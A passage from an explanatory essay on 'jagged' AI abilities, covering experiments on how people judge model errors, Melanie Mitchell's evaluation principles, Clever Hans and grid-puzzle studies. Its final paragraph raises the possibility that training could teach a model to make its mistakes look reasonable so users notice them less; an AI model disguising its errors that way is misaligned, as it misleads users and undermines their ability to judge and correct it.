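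The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, but that difference could easily be chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI in general slightly more than errors on hard ones.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept abilities unlike their own if the pattern is clear. Nobody expects a calculator to hold a conversation, or doubts its sums because it can't. People can also easily learn from ten examples that a system fails on simple diagrams, whereas a chatbot's users see scattered errors on many subjects.

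The effect did appear among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors, they bid much less if the errors were on easy diagrams. This suggests that familiarity reduces projection, but the analysis was exploratory, and reading about AI is different from using it. The researchers also planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a current model's own mistakes.

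Two other results are relevant but less direct. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, which fits the excessive confidence in ChatGPT on easy problems. But simple tasks leave little time to save, so people could overestimate the benefits even if they judged the AI's accuracy correctly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) asked twelve of its own authors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, to forecast how an AI agent would do. Their estimates of the agent's chance of meeting the highest standard ranged from 10% or less to 95%, so people who work in the field evidently don't all have the same expectations.

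### Jagged intelligence

Karpathy called this mixture of abilities "jagged", and "jagged intelligence" is now a common name for it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who worked with Martha Lewis to test GPT models on shuffled alphabets, describes it in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) as excellent performance on some problems and surprising failure on similar ones.

One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis are still kiwis he picked. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made several models much less accurate.

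Mitchell argues that tests designed for people contain hidden assumptions. A bar exam score can predict how well a law graduate will handle other legal work partly because the graduate has not memorized much of the internet. A model may have, in which case its score may predict much less. An examiner who interprets the model's score like a graduate's is using the "person" column of the numerical example for a model.

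Her essay attributes jaggedness to the intrinsic limits of language models, and quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The examples alone can't establish this, because some of the failures come from how models receive their input, and reasoning training has removed or reduced others.

### Learning from horses and babies

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and proposes studying it with methods that psychologists use for animals and babies. She sets out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in 2025:

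- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in the subject.
- Doubt your hypothesis, and run control experiments that could rule out other explanations.
- Vary the questions to see whether the ability holds up.
- Ask what mechanism produces the answers.
- Distinguish competence from performance.
- Study the errors, and publish negative results.

Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, is the classic example of why control experiments matter. In 1904 an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed, and more correct answers under the usual conditions would never have revealed this.

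Research on babies shows how long such checking can take. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly always reached for the helper. Five years later, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in the pushing scene instead, babies preferred the puppet that pushed. The original team's lead author disputed this, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

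Mitchell's group applied the same approach to puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects each pair and applies it to a new grid. The group also asked people and three reasoning models to state their rules. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In one puzzle, people saw that the rule was about horizontal and vertical shapes. OpenAI's o3 stated a wrong rule that happened to produce the right grid. Google's Gemini found a rule based on the size of the numbers that stood for the colours, which fit all the examples but gave the wrong grid.

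Gemini clearly inferred a different rule than people did from the same examples, but the input format helps explain why. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with 8 for light blue, while people saw only colours. Giving people the same tables would show how much of the difference remains when the format is the same.

### Whether people are jagged too

One could reply that human abilities are just as uneven, and seem even only because we judge them by human tasks. Most people can recognize a friend in a crowd but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, which a calculator does easily. Literary Hub's *How Animal Intelligence Helps Us Speculate About the Alien Mind* makes a similar point about animals, whose abilities suit the problems of their environments.

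Whether accuracy falls steadily as tasks get harder depends on how difficulty is measured. Suppose people score 95%, 80%, 50% and 20% on tasks A, B, C and D, while a model scores 80%, 50%, 95% and 60%. In this order, human accuracy falls steadily while the model's rises and falls. If we instead order the tasks by the model's accuracy (C, A, D, B), the model's scores fall steadily and people score 50%, 95%, 20% and 80%. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment defined difficulty by human errors, so average human accuracy had to fall smoothly as difficulty increased.

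This reply explains why a model can seem to find hard tasks easy and easy tasks hard, but not why it would solve one version of a problem and fail another that requires the same calculation, as with the kiwis or the shift ciphers. People do this too, for example when they solve the card puzzle about drinking ages but not the one about letters and numbers, so the difference is one of degree. Reordering the tasks also doesn't change how well a person's score on one task predicts their score on another. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, it is still largely an open question whether AI systems have a similarly consistent ranking of ability.

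Even if the reply is right, the people deciding when to use a model will still judge it by human standards. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if people can't tell where it is reliable. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

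Raux suggests in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that training could give more weight to the mistakes that most damage people's trust. This might make a model's abilities easier to predict. But it could also teach the model to make its mistakes look reasonable, so users would find them harder to notice.
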